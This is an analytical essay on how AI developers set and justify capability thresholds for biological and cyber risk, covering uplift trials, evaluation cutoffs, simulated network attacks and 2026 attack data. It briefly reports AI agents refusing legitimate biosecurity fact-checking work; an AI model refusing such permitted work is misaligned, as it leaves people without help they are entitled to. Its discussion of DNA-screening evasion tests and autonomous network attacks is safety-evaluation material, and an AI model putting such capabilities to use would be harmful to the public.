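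### Where 5 and 2.8 came from

Anthropic attributed the two ratios to its "threat analysis". It also wrote that it was not sure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. The 2.8 looks more like a calculated result than a round number someone picked. But as Ho and Berg complain, readers cannot see the grading rubric or tell where the cutoffs came from.

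Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker guide to danger than real attempts, which also take hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It still adopted a "similar" uplift threshold for the written trial, to be conservative. This suggests that the ratios originally described real-world success, where a fivefold increase is possible. An attacker's chance of success could rise from 1% to 5%, for example, but a trial score that starts at 25% can at most quadruple. If AI improves written plans more easily than real attacks, the lower ratio was a cautious choice for the trial, but the upper ratio was not, because no model could reach it.

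Anthropic did not publish its probabilistic model, so people could not argue about its assumptions. Righetti's baseline of about 2,000 expected deaths a year from lone attackers offers a rough comparison. If an AI model multiplied every such attacker's chance of success by 2.8 and changed nothing else, it would add 3,600 expected deaths a year, and multiplying it by 5 would add 8,000. Anthropic may have used very different figures, but if it had published them, readers could have disputed whether that many deaths was "acceptable".

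Companies can partly defend withholding details as a safety measure, because a rubric for grading weapons plans could help someone write a better plan. Ho and Berg accept that this probably explains some of the missing detail, but they doubt that it explains all of it, because nobody could misuse the maximum possible score on the trial. Nor could anyone misuse the number of deaths a company is prepared to risk. A US agency that imposed these cutoffs by regulation would have had to explain them, as OSHA's defeats in court show. Where details are too dangerous to publish, a company could let an outside evaluator inspect the model and report whether the cutoffs follow from it.

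Companies that publish no cutoffs avoid this kind of scrutiny, so the criticism falls hardest on Anthropic, which disclosed more than its competitors. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any.

### Cutoffs on other tests

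Anthropic also used two cutoffs for a pair of long virology tasks, in which a model has to work through designing and producing a virus. A score below 50% counted as evidence that the model had not reached the lower biological threshold, and a score above 80% counted as evidence that it had. Scores in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle band.

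Anthropic gave no reason for choosing 50% and 80%. Both cutoffs are easier to reach when a model gets more attempts. On the second task, Anthropic reported a "pass@5" score, which normally means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a pass@5 score of 80% corresponds to a 28% success rate per attempt, and a score of 50% corresponds to 13%.

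On a different test, of creative biology, Anthropic preferred the average to the best attempt because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. An attacker with five virus designs might have the same problem. Opus 4 averaged 45% on the creative biology test, but would have scored 81% if Anthropic had counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Counting the best attempt is more cautious, but the choice of method can change a score by more than the gap between Anthropic's cutoffs.

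Anthropic set a lower ratio for trained scientists. Before its trial of Claude Opus 4.5 with biology PhDs, it registered that either uplift of more than 2 times or fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of a possible 18 would be an important warning sign. The group with AI averaged 5.8 critical errors and scored 66.8%, which was 1.97 times the control score and one percentage point short of double.

The trial's conditions may have affected that result. Participants had four days, compared with two in the earlier trial of Opus 4, and the control group averaged about 34% instead of 27%. A higher control score lowers the maximum possible ratio, in this case from 3.7 to 2.9. Anthropic compared each model with the control group from its own trial, which is the fairest comparison available, but a cutoff of 2 can be harder to reach in a longer trial.

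Anthropic called these cutoffs "highly conservative" because a single critical error would probably ruin a protocol, and because the ability to write a protocol may be weak evidence of the ability to carry it out. Those are good reasons not to treat a ratio of 2 as proof of danger, but they don't explain why the warning sign was 2 rather than 1.5 or 3.

One of Anthropic's cutoffs needs less explanation because its connection to a threat model is clear. In a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, a model reaches the cutoff if it can design DNA for at least one dangerous virus that would both assemble correctly and get past several screening methods. An attacker who orders from a supplier that screens needs to do exactly this. Neither Opus 4 nor Opus 4.5 met both conditions. The cutoff still doesn't indicate how much harm would follow.

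xAI has numbers of a different kind. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its framework is concerned with misuse that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Like the figures in California's SB 53, these describe the severity of an event but not how probable it may be. They also aren't scores on a test. xAI's draft framework, from February 2025, had included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version in August left the capability thresholds out.

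### Thresholds in words

The three leading developers describe their lower biological thresholds in similar language. Anterola and colleagues collected the wording, which the table shortens:

| Developer and date of wording | What the model must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Give novices "meaningful" help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
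| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Give people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not part of the wording |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Tools available in 2023, under its 2025 tests |

Google DeepMind's version comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the company does not define "severe", so testers have no limit to calculate from. OpenAI's version concerns what a model enables a novice to do, regardless of how many novices would try.

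The choice of comparison year could change whether a model meets the threshold. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so a model only as helpful as the chatbots of 2023 might provide meaningful help by OpenAI's standard but no added help by Anthropic's. Anterola and colleagues think a common standard for this lower threshold is feasible, but would base it on shared measurements because agreement on vague phrases means little.

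Without a common standard, developers can treat similar hacking abilities differently. In April 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its "High" threshold and added safeguards. That same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network attack. Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no hacking threshold for it to trigger. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had described the danger without setting an exact threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

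### From fixed tests to case-by-case arguments

By late 2025, Anthropic's newest models were beginning to exceed its cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a set of AI research tasks with a cutoff of 0.6, and it passed most of the cutoffs in a second set of tasks. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not do a junior researcher's job, partly because none of the 18 staff members who tried it on their own work thought it could. On biology, Anthropic wrote that the case for the model being below the upper threshold was "less clear" than it would like, because it had a limited understanding of the attackers involved and of how a model's abilities translate into risk.

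In February 2026 Anthropic adopted the third version of its policy. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, says this version places less emphasis on whether a model passes a particular threshold and more on the overall risk. Anterola and colleagues report that by April the policy no longer specified in advance which test results would indicate that a model had reached a biological threshold. Instead, it called for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe.

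A company that decides case by case can consider evidence that a fixed test would miss, such as an expert's finding that a model makes fewer serious mistakes than its predecessors. It also has more freedom to decide after seeing the results. Outsiders can compare a score with a fixed cutoff, but they have to judge how convincing a case-by-case argument is, often without access to the underlying evidence.

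Anthropic also changed its upper biological threshold twice in about half a year:

| Wording | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program |
| April 2026 | Significantly help actors such as moderately resourced teams with experts make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
| Version 3.3, later in 2026 | Functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon |

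The April wording caused problems almost immediately. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that if the wording was taken at face value, "many models already" gave significant help of this kind. It considered this reading too literal and unrelated to the risks it was worried about, and said it would probably revise the text. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records the revision, which Anthropic described as a clarification rather than a substantive change.

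Replacing a team's best specialists is harder than helping the team. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. This is close to the April wording, but Anthropic judged, with much less confidence than for earlier models, that Mythos 5 had not reached the upper threshold.

A critic could say that Anthropic raised the threshold just as its models were reaching it. Anthropic could reply that it had announced its intention before Mythos 5 came out, and that a threshold many existing models already pass is no use for deciding which new ones need more protection. Both accounts fit the public record. If the threshold had come with an estimate of harm, anyone could have checked whether the new wording allowed more harm than the old.

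The rewording made less practical difference than it might have. The June 2026 essay *do ai biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protections against both known and novel weapons, although it judged that Mythos 5 had reached only the lower threshold. The essay proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model weakens the bottlenecks in an attack. These levels could make decisions about models in that range more predictable, but someone would have to choose and justify a cutoff for each one.

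In September 2026 Anthropic judged that the next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, also could not replace rare experts. Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed with the decision but not with how the company reached it. They objected that it relied on the opinions of very few people, possibly fewer than ten, and that only three experts assessed how much the model would help with chemical weapons. They also suspected that one automated test underestimated the model, because they estimated that the people it was compared with had two to ten times its resources. Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had arranged outside reviews for some other risks.

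Few people know enough to judge whether a plan for a novel weapon would work, so a small panel may be unavoidable. Its size matters more when there is no fixed cutoff, because replacing two or three experts could change the decision. A company could reduce this problem by asking each expert to write down beforehand what would count as a worrying result.

The best defense of the new approach is that AI is progressing quickly. A policy that listed particular tests and scores could be out of date in months, and the company would then have to keep rewriting it or base its safeguards on tests that no longer meant anything. But a company can leave the tests out of its general policy and still commit to a cutoff shortly before each trial, as Anthropic did when it registered the ratio of 2 for Opus 4.5. The registered number may still be arbitrary, but the company can't change it after seeing the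 result.

Some newer tests, such as OpenAI's simulated laboratory project for GPT-6.2, have no cutoff. Companies can also control who gets access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presented two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2. Under this arrangement, preventing harm depends more on whether the safeguards and vetting work than on exactly where the capability cutoff lies.

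### Twelve frameworks compared

Many other companies have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria covered whether a company had defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored highest on these with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and hardly any explained how they had chosen one. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for numeric capability thresholds.

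These scores measure what companies have written down, not whether their cutoffs are in the right place. A company could score well for a precise cutoff that is far too high, and one with careful internal methods could score badly because it publishes little. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge this and publish their reasons for each score so that readers can disagree. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third overall. The study covers Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025, before the company stopped specifying tests in advance.

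Developers could object that a numeric risk tolerance would look more precise than it is. Cohere, the lowest scorer overall, makes a related argument when it leaves some risks, including AI systems that copy themselves, out of its framework because it considers the research on their likelihood too immature. SaferAI's own work on hacking gives the objection some support. Its ransomware estimates, which Malcolm Murray, the scoring study's second author, also worked on, gave a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion for yearly damage with late-2025 AI. That range is too wide to show whether a company had kept a promise to hold damage below $500 million.

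The uncertainty is just as large when a company writes "severe" or "meaningful" instead of a number, but it is harder for readers to see, and so are changes to the threshold. Outsiders could tell that Grok 4 had passed xAI's draft thresholds for hacking because xAI had published specific thresholds. The company may have had a good reason to drop them, such as finding that they were too strict, but SaferAI's researchers note that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has corrected its thresholds or weakened them unless it explains the change. A company worried about false precision could publish a range, the cutoff it chose within that range and why it chose that cutoff.

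Anterola and colleagues make the complaint most bluntly, writing that companies have produced their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification", and often apply them through private tests that nobody else can repeat. A company with weak thresholds can then claim to be as careful as its rivals, which puts pressure on them to relax theirs. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that every company would measure in the same way and could exceed.

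Their own attempt illustrates how hard it is to avoid judgment, since most of the inputs to their hacking estimate are their own judgments. For biology, they propose that the minimum threshold take effect if AI multiplies the chance of a successful attack by more than a preset ratio in at least a tenth of simulations. Their example ratio is 2, from Anthropic's trial with biology PhDs.

In that trial, however, 2 was a ratio between scores on written protocols, while in their proposal it would be a ratio between chances of carrying out an attack, which could be far larger or smaller for the same model. Neither the trial nor the proposal derives the number from expected harm. If regulators adopted the example as it stands, they would be setting an industry-wide standard based on a warning sign that one company chose for one experiment and said it might change.

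## Thresholds defended without an estimate of harm

Developers and researchers also defend thresholds without estimating deaths or losses. They argue that safeguards should begin when nobody can rule out a danger, when a model does something that no earlier model could, or when AI progress suddenly speeds up. If any of these arguments works on its own, the huge ranges in the harm estimates matter much less.

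### Acting when nobody can rule out danger

Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its lower biological threshold, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Later that year, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card. OpenAI had used the same wording in its system card for an earlier product, *ChatGPT agent*.

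The argument for these decisions runs roughly as follows:

1. If the model is dangerous, the harm could be enormous and impossible to undo.
2. The developer's evidence does not show that the model is safe.
3. Safeguards cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.
4. So the developer should apply them until it has evidence that the model is safe.

One objection is that no evidence can show that a model is perfectly safe, so the argument covers every model, including the chatbots of 2023. Anthropic avoided this by accepting low test results as reassurance. It released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 with only its ordinary safeguards, because Sonnet 4's results did not come near the levels that concerned it. But there is still a cutoff where results stop being reassuring, and someone has to justify its position. Opus 4's uplift ratio of 2.53 was within the range Anthropic had called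 acceptable, yet the company was not reassured. OpenAI's phrase provides even less basis for a cutoff, because a company also lacks definitive evidence that its weakest model is dangerous.

Anthropic had made part of its decision before it had the evidence. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to give its next most advanced model the stricter protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them early. Those are good reasons, but they don't depend on how much harm the model could do.

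Harm comes back into the argument through the cost of the safeguards. Suppose, to invent some figures, that biology filters cost a developer and its users $50 million a year and would prevent half of the epidemics the model would otherwise cause, and that an epidemic would do $1 trillion in damage. The filters are worth their cost if the model would otherwise raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by more than:

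$50 million ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 0.01 percentage points

The developer only needs to know whether the probability is above one in 10,000, which is much easier than estimating it precisely. Even a very wide estimate can sometimes be enough. But the break-even probability depends on the safeguard. If withholding the model cost $5 billion a year and removed all of the risk, it would be justified only if the model raised the chance of harm by more than 0.5 percentage points, and many people who favor filters would oppose withholding it.

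Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that real-world statistics cannot support an estimate of the risk, but it also rejects "extraordinarily restrictive measures" whose drawbacks would be out of proportion to their benefits. That judgment requires at least a rough idea of how much harm the measures would prevent. A developer acting as a precaution therefore needs to know less about harm, but it still needs to believe that the risk is above some minimum, and it should state that minimum.

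### What evidence could lift the safeguards

Under a precautionary approach, a developer must show that a model is safe before removing safeguards, but the developer also decides what counts as proof. Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to its ordinary safeguards if it determined that the model had not reached the threshold. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about how a model reaching a threshold differs from a model being treated as if it had. The safeguards are the same either way, but a provisional decision lets the company remove them later without overturning an earlier finding that the model reached the threshold.

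The most natural evidence would be an uplift trial in which AI made no difference, but the trial would have to be very large. Even if every novice with AI failed at a realistic task, the trial would need about 300 of them to show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Even 0.1% of the 20 million science graduates in Righetti's estimate would be 20,000 people.

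Developers can also interpret a negative result in more than one way. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people, some with Claude and the others with only the internet, and found no evidence of uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that everyone did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, which suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many people thought. That interpretation is reasonable, but someone else could have found the result reassuring, since the participants evidently did not need AI to succeed. A developer can find grounds for concern in almost any result unless it says beforehand which result would be reassuring.

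In February 2026, Active Site's much larger trial found no significant effect on its main outcome. That April, Anthropic still treated its new models as having passed the lower biological threshold. This was defensible because the new models were considerably better than the ones in the trial, but trials may always finish too late to show that the newest model is below the threshold. The precautionary decisions have lasted. A year after GPT-5, OpenAI was still "treating" new models as High in biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update* (2026). A developer that wanted its safeguards to be provisional could commit in advance to removing them if, say, 300 novices all failed at a specified task.

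### Imposing precaution on other companies

A company can add costs to its own products for almost any reason, but a regulator needs a stronger justification because it imposes costs on others. A rule that presumes every model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise would resemble OSHA's default assumption about carcinogens, which the Supreme Court did not accept in place of a finding of significant risk. European courts allow more precaution but still require scientific evidence of a risk. Opus 4's large effect on written attack plans might count as such evidence, but merely stating that nobody can rule out the danger probably would not.

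A legislature could put the burden of proof on AI developers, as legislatures have done with drug makers, who must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Clinical trials are an accepted way to do this, but there is no agreed test that would show an AI model is safe, so a similar law might require safeguards on every capable model indefinitely.

The costs also differ between developers. Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers, expected them to add only moderate computing costs, and exempts customers it has vetted. A developer that lets people download its weights cannot rely on such filters, because users can remove them. The same rule could keep that developer from publishing its model at all, which is closer to the $5 billion case than the $50 million one. Downloadable models may be more dangerous and therefore justify a higher cost, but a regulator making that argument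 would need a better estimate of harm than Anthropic did.

### The first completed attack

The hacking threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, which does not depend on their dollar figures, is a model's first full completion of The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack. They reason that:

1. No model from before 2026 completed the attack, and then two models did so within weeks of each other.
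2. Going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is a real change in what AI can do, and outsiders can check it.
3. People will find it harder to dispute a threshold at that change than one at a success rate of, say, 5%, which someone would have to defend.

These are the results they cite:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
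| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The change looks sudden in the last column but gradual in the one before it. Long attacks can make steady improvement look like a jump. A model that gets through each step 90% of the time would complete all 32 steps in 3% of attempts. At 95% per step, it would complete them in 19% of attempts, and at 98%, in 52%. The jump matters more to a criminal who needs the model to do everything than to one with some skill, who could have taken over from Opus 4.6 halfway through.

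The jump is also less certain than the table suggests. The UK's AI Security Institute, which built the simulation, reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* attributes the six completions to a newer version of the model. It also reports three completions for GPT-5.5, while OpenAI's figures show two. By the institute's count, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview did equally well.

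Some of the zeros are also weak evidence, because Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex each had only five runs with the full computing budget. Five failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 45%, so an earlier model might have completed the attack if the institute had run more attempts.

### One success in ten runs

Anterola and colleagues propose that safeguards begin only if the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate is above zero, so that the threshold does not depend on "a single noisy draw". They calculate the interval with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact even for small samples.

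Requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for a model's success rate to be above zero doesn't serve its purpose. The lower end is zero if the model fails every time, but one success in any number of runs raises it above zero, because a single success proves that the success rate is not zero. With one success in ten runs, for example, the lower end is 0.25%. The rule is therefore the same as checking whether the model ever succeeded, and it gives no protection against one lucky run.

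What matters much more is the number of runs. The table gives the chance that a model would trigger safeguards under the proposed rule, with 10 or 100 runs, and under a stricter rule that requires three successes in ten:

| True success rate | At least 1 success in 10 | At least 1 success in 100 | At least 3 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 100% | 32% |

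Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of runs in advance but do not propose a number, and choosing one has much the same effect as choosing a cutoff. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, a developer that chose ten runs would have a good chance of avoiding safeguards, while one that chose 100 would have almost none.

The lower end of the interval is above 5% only if the model succeeds at least three times in ten. Luck would rarely trigger a rule that required three successes, but the rule would miss a model with a 20% success rate about two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.5 would meet the cutoff by the institute's count but not by OpenAI's. Someone would also have to defend the 5% figure, which Anterola and colleagues hoped to avoid.

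A threshold based on a single success could instead be defended on the grounds that a model can't guess its way through a 32-step attack and an attacker can keep trying. With a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. This is a good reason to take even one completed run seriously, but it relies on assumptions about how attacks cause harm, namely that failed attempts take few resources and do not alert the target.

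### Why the computing budget must be fixed

Testers gave most of the models up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit caps how long it can work. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by as much as 59%, and the gains showed no sign of leveling off. A model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might therefore succeed with a higher limit.

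Without a fixed budget, a developer could keep its model below the threshold by giving it less computing power. Testers could also record a "first" success just because they had used more computing power than before. Anterola and colleagues would therefore fix both the budget and the software that lets the model use tools.

A fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but fairness does not justify choosing 100 million tokens in particular. Attackers are limited by money and can buy more tokens when prices fall. To keep the test relevant, a regulator would have to estimate how much a plausible attacker would spend and update the token budget as prices change.

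### Which network counts

The choice of network matters even more. The Last Ones is small and weakly defended. The model starts with access to the network, nobody tries to stop it, and it is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

The institute has since built harder networks. On December 1, 2026, it reported results for one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12 and that the computing for its quickest run cost about $50. It adds that a setup error gave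 the model a head start and that the simulation had no security team.

This change, from never to always, is even more striking than the one in April. If a visible change were enough to justify a threshold, the threshold would be at GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview based on The Last Ones, but at GPT-6 Astra based on Zero Energy. Each new test that models eventually solve would add another candidate. Anyone who prefers the earlier threshold has to argue that attacks on small, weakly defended networks do enough damage to justify safeguards. They may well be right, but that is an argument about harm, even if it doesn't need a dollar figure.

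### The speed of AI progress

Anterola and colleagues base their threshold for AI that automates AI research on the speed of AI progress, because they cannot model how such AI would lead to harm. They worry that it could create new dangers faster than defenses can adapt, and could produce models that people find harder to understand and control. They would set the threshold at progress five times faster than trend for at least three months.

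The number comes from OpenAI, whose threshold refers to a generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is double the expected rate, which Anterola and colleagues interpret as an average over a year. They show that both would put AI a year ahead of its trend:

(5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

(2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

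Testing whether a company has crossed the proposed threshold takes three steps:

1. Measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Researchers can add harder tests as models master the old ones.
2. Calculate a baseline rate of progress from a fixed period, such as 2024. If the period moved forward each year, gradual acceleration would raise the baseline and might never count as a break.
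3. Compare the company's newest leading model with one it released at least three months earlier, and divide the rate of improvement by the baseline.

For example, Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, and Opus 4.5 had scored 145 134 days earlier, a gain of 43.6 points a year. The baseline, from two Claude models released about a year apart, was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach five times the baseline rate. The scores are approximate, but an error of two points in the baseline gain would change the ratio only to 2.4 or 3.0.

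By the same figures, Anthropic gained about seven months on its trend in those 134 days, at more than double the baseline rate. Whether this met Anthropic's own threshold depends on whether the pace would last and whether automated research was plausibly behind it. The threshold proposed by Anterola and colleagues is equivalent to Anthropic's only in the case they chose. If AI progressed at four times the baseline rate for two years, it would end up six years ahead of trend without reaching five times the baseline rate. Anterola and colleagues present their threshold as a minimum that every company could accept, but it would miss that much larger acceleration.

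One objection is that progress might speed up because companies bought more computing power, not because AI was doing the research. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress could deserve extra safeguards whatever its cause, because it would also increase the risks from hacking and biological weapons. That reply depends on the amount of harm, which the index does not measure. A 16-point gain could add far more danger at one level of ability than at another.

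The threshold may also be crossed too late. A new model's score reflects research done before the model existed, so by the time the score breaks the trend, the model may already be speeding up work on its successor. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, so Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may need to check models before release.

Setting the threshold at five times the old speed of AI progress assumes that safeguards can wait while AI advances at four times that speed. Nobody has shown this, but researchers could test it without estimating deaths or dollars, by measuring how long defenders take to adapt. Suppose companies and governments needed six months to prepare for what used to be a year of AI progress. They could keep up with double the old speed but no more, so a threshold of five would be much too high.

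## Checking a threshold against events

Whoever sets a cutoff is predicting that models scoring above it will do more harm than models scoring below it. Validation means checking that prediction against evidence gathered separately from the judgment used to set the cutoff. Licensing boards, universities and employers have long checked their exams this way, and people who set AI cutoffs could use the same methods.

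### How examiners check a passing score

Licensing boards often ask a panel of judges to imagine a candidate who is only just good enough. Each judge estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly and adds up the chances. The average of the judges' totals becomes the passing score.

Suppose five virologists did this for the 100-question virology test, imagining a model just good enough to get a novice past a bottleneck, and their totals were 45, 55, 60, 65 and 75. The average is 60, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46 to 74 because there are so few judges and they disagree so much. A different panel might well have averaged 50 or 70.

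Close agreement among judges would make the threshold more stable but wouldn't make it right, because judges can share a mistake. For example, the virologists who forecast the results of Active Site's trial expected far more novices to succeed than actually did. Examiners therefore also check whether scores predict the outcome they care about. A university compares admission scores with later grades, and an employer compares test scores with job performance.

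For an AI cutoff, the outcome is harm. A false alarm is a model that scores above the cutoff but would not have added more harm than society tolerates, even without safeguards. A miss is a model that scores below the cutoff and does add that much. Here is an invented record of 50 models with a cutoff of 60%:

| | Would add too much harm | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 60% or more | 12 | 8 (false alarms) | 20 |
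| Scores below 60% | 3 (misses) | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 15 | 35 | 50 |

Suppose that raising the cutoff to 70% would cut false alarms from 8 to 2 but increase misses from 3 to 7. The higher cutoff produces fewer errors in total, 9 instead of 11. But it is the worse choice for anyone who considers a miss more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, as nearly everyone would for biological weapons.

False alarms still do harm, because safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes using AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused some of the work, and Turner finished the checking by hand.

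Nobody could fill in the top row of this table from experience, because developers add safeguards to models that score above the cutoff, and nobody can observe what those models would have done without them. Employers have the same problem, since they don't see how rejected applicants would have performed. SEPTA mistakenly hired a police applicant who had failed its running test, and it learned only through that mistake that someone who failed could be an excellent officer.

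### The attacks of autumn 2026

Hacking offers the best chance to check a threshold against events, because attacks are common and some victims report them. In April 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its High threshold for hacking. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. In November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2026) described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

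Industry figures also show a rise. Clients of Marsh, an insurance broker, reported 48 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of May and 105 in the last two weeks of October, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). A gap that large would rarely occur by chance if the incidents were independent, but they may not be, because attackers can use one flaw against many companies in the same week. The May figure is also a poor baseline for measuring GPT-5.5's effect, because OpenAI had already released the model.

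Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and most reported dramatic increases in breaches in October. Many put the increase between 30% and 100% (Satter, 2026, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*). The figures cannot be averaged because some firms compared October with the same period in 2025 and others with the rest of 2026. If AI caused increases of this size and they lasted, Anterola and colleagues' assumption of 10% to 20% more attempts at common types of attack would look too low.

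### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

The number of recorded software flaws has grown even faster. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that one public tracker counted 97,664 for 2026 by November 14, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck, a security company, attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Many of them are researchers and companies who want the flaws fixed, so the total is a poor measure of harm.

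VulnCheck also finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. If the share stays the same while the number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. The share has changed over longer periods, however. It was 2.7% in late 2023, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), and 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to its summary page, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

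The share is hard to interpret in any case. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 30% had been public for more than a year, so the company is partly dividing old flaws by new ones. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, never divides one count by the other. Its makers point out that more organizations can now register flaws, which raises the number recorded but not the number exploited.

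Looking directly at exploited flaws is more useful. The table adds figures from Cisco's research unit Talos, reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026), and from Google, reported in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026).

| Who counted | Comparison | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
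|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the six months before | up 45% | up 10% |
| Talos | 2026 with a year earlier | up 105% | up 37% |
| Google | Monthly average for January to August 2026 with 2025 | doubled between January and August | up about 70% |

All three found more exploited flaws, but they disagree about how many more, partly because they keep different lists. VulnCheck concluded that AI's effect had been "real but modest". Its data end in June, before the rise in attacks, and it warns that attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public.

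### What the losses show so far

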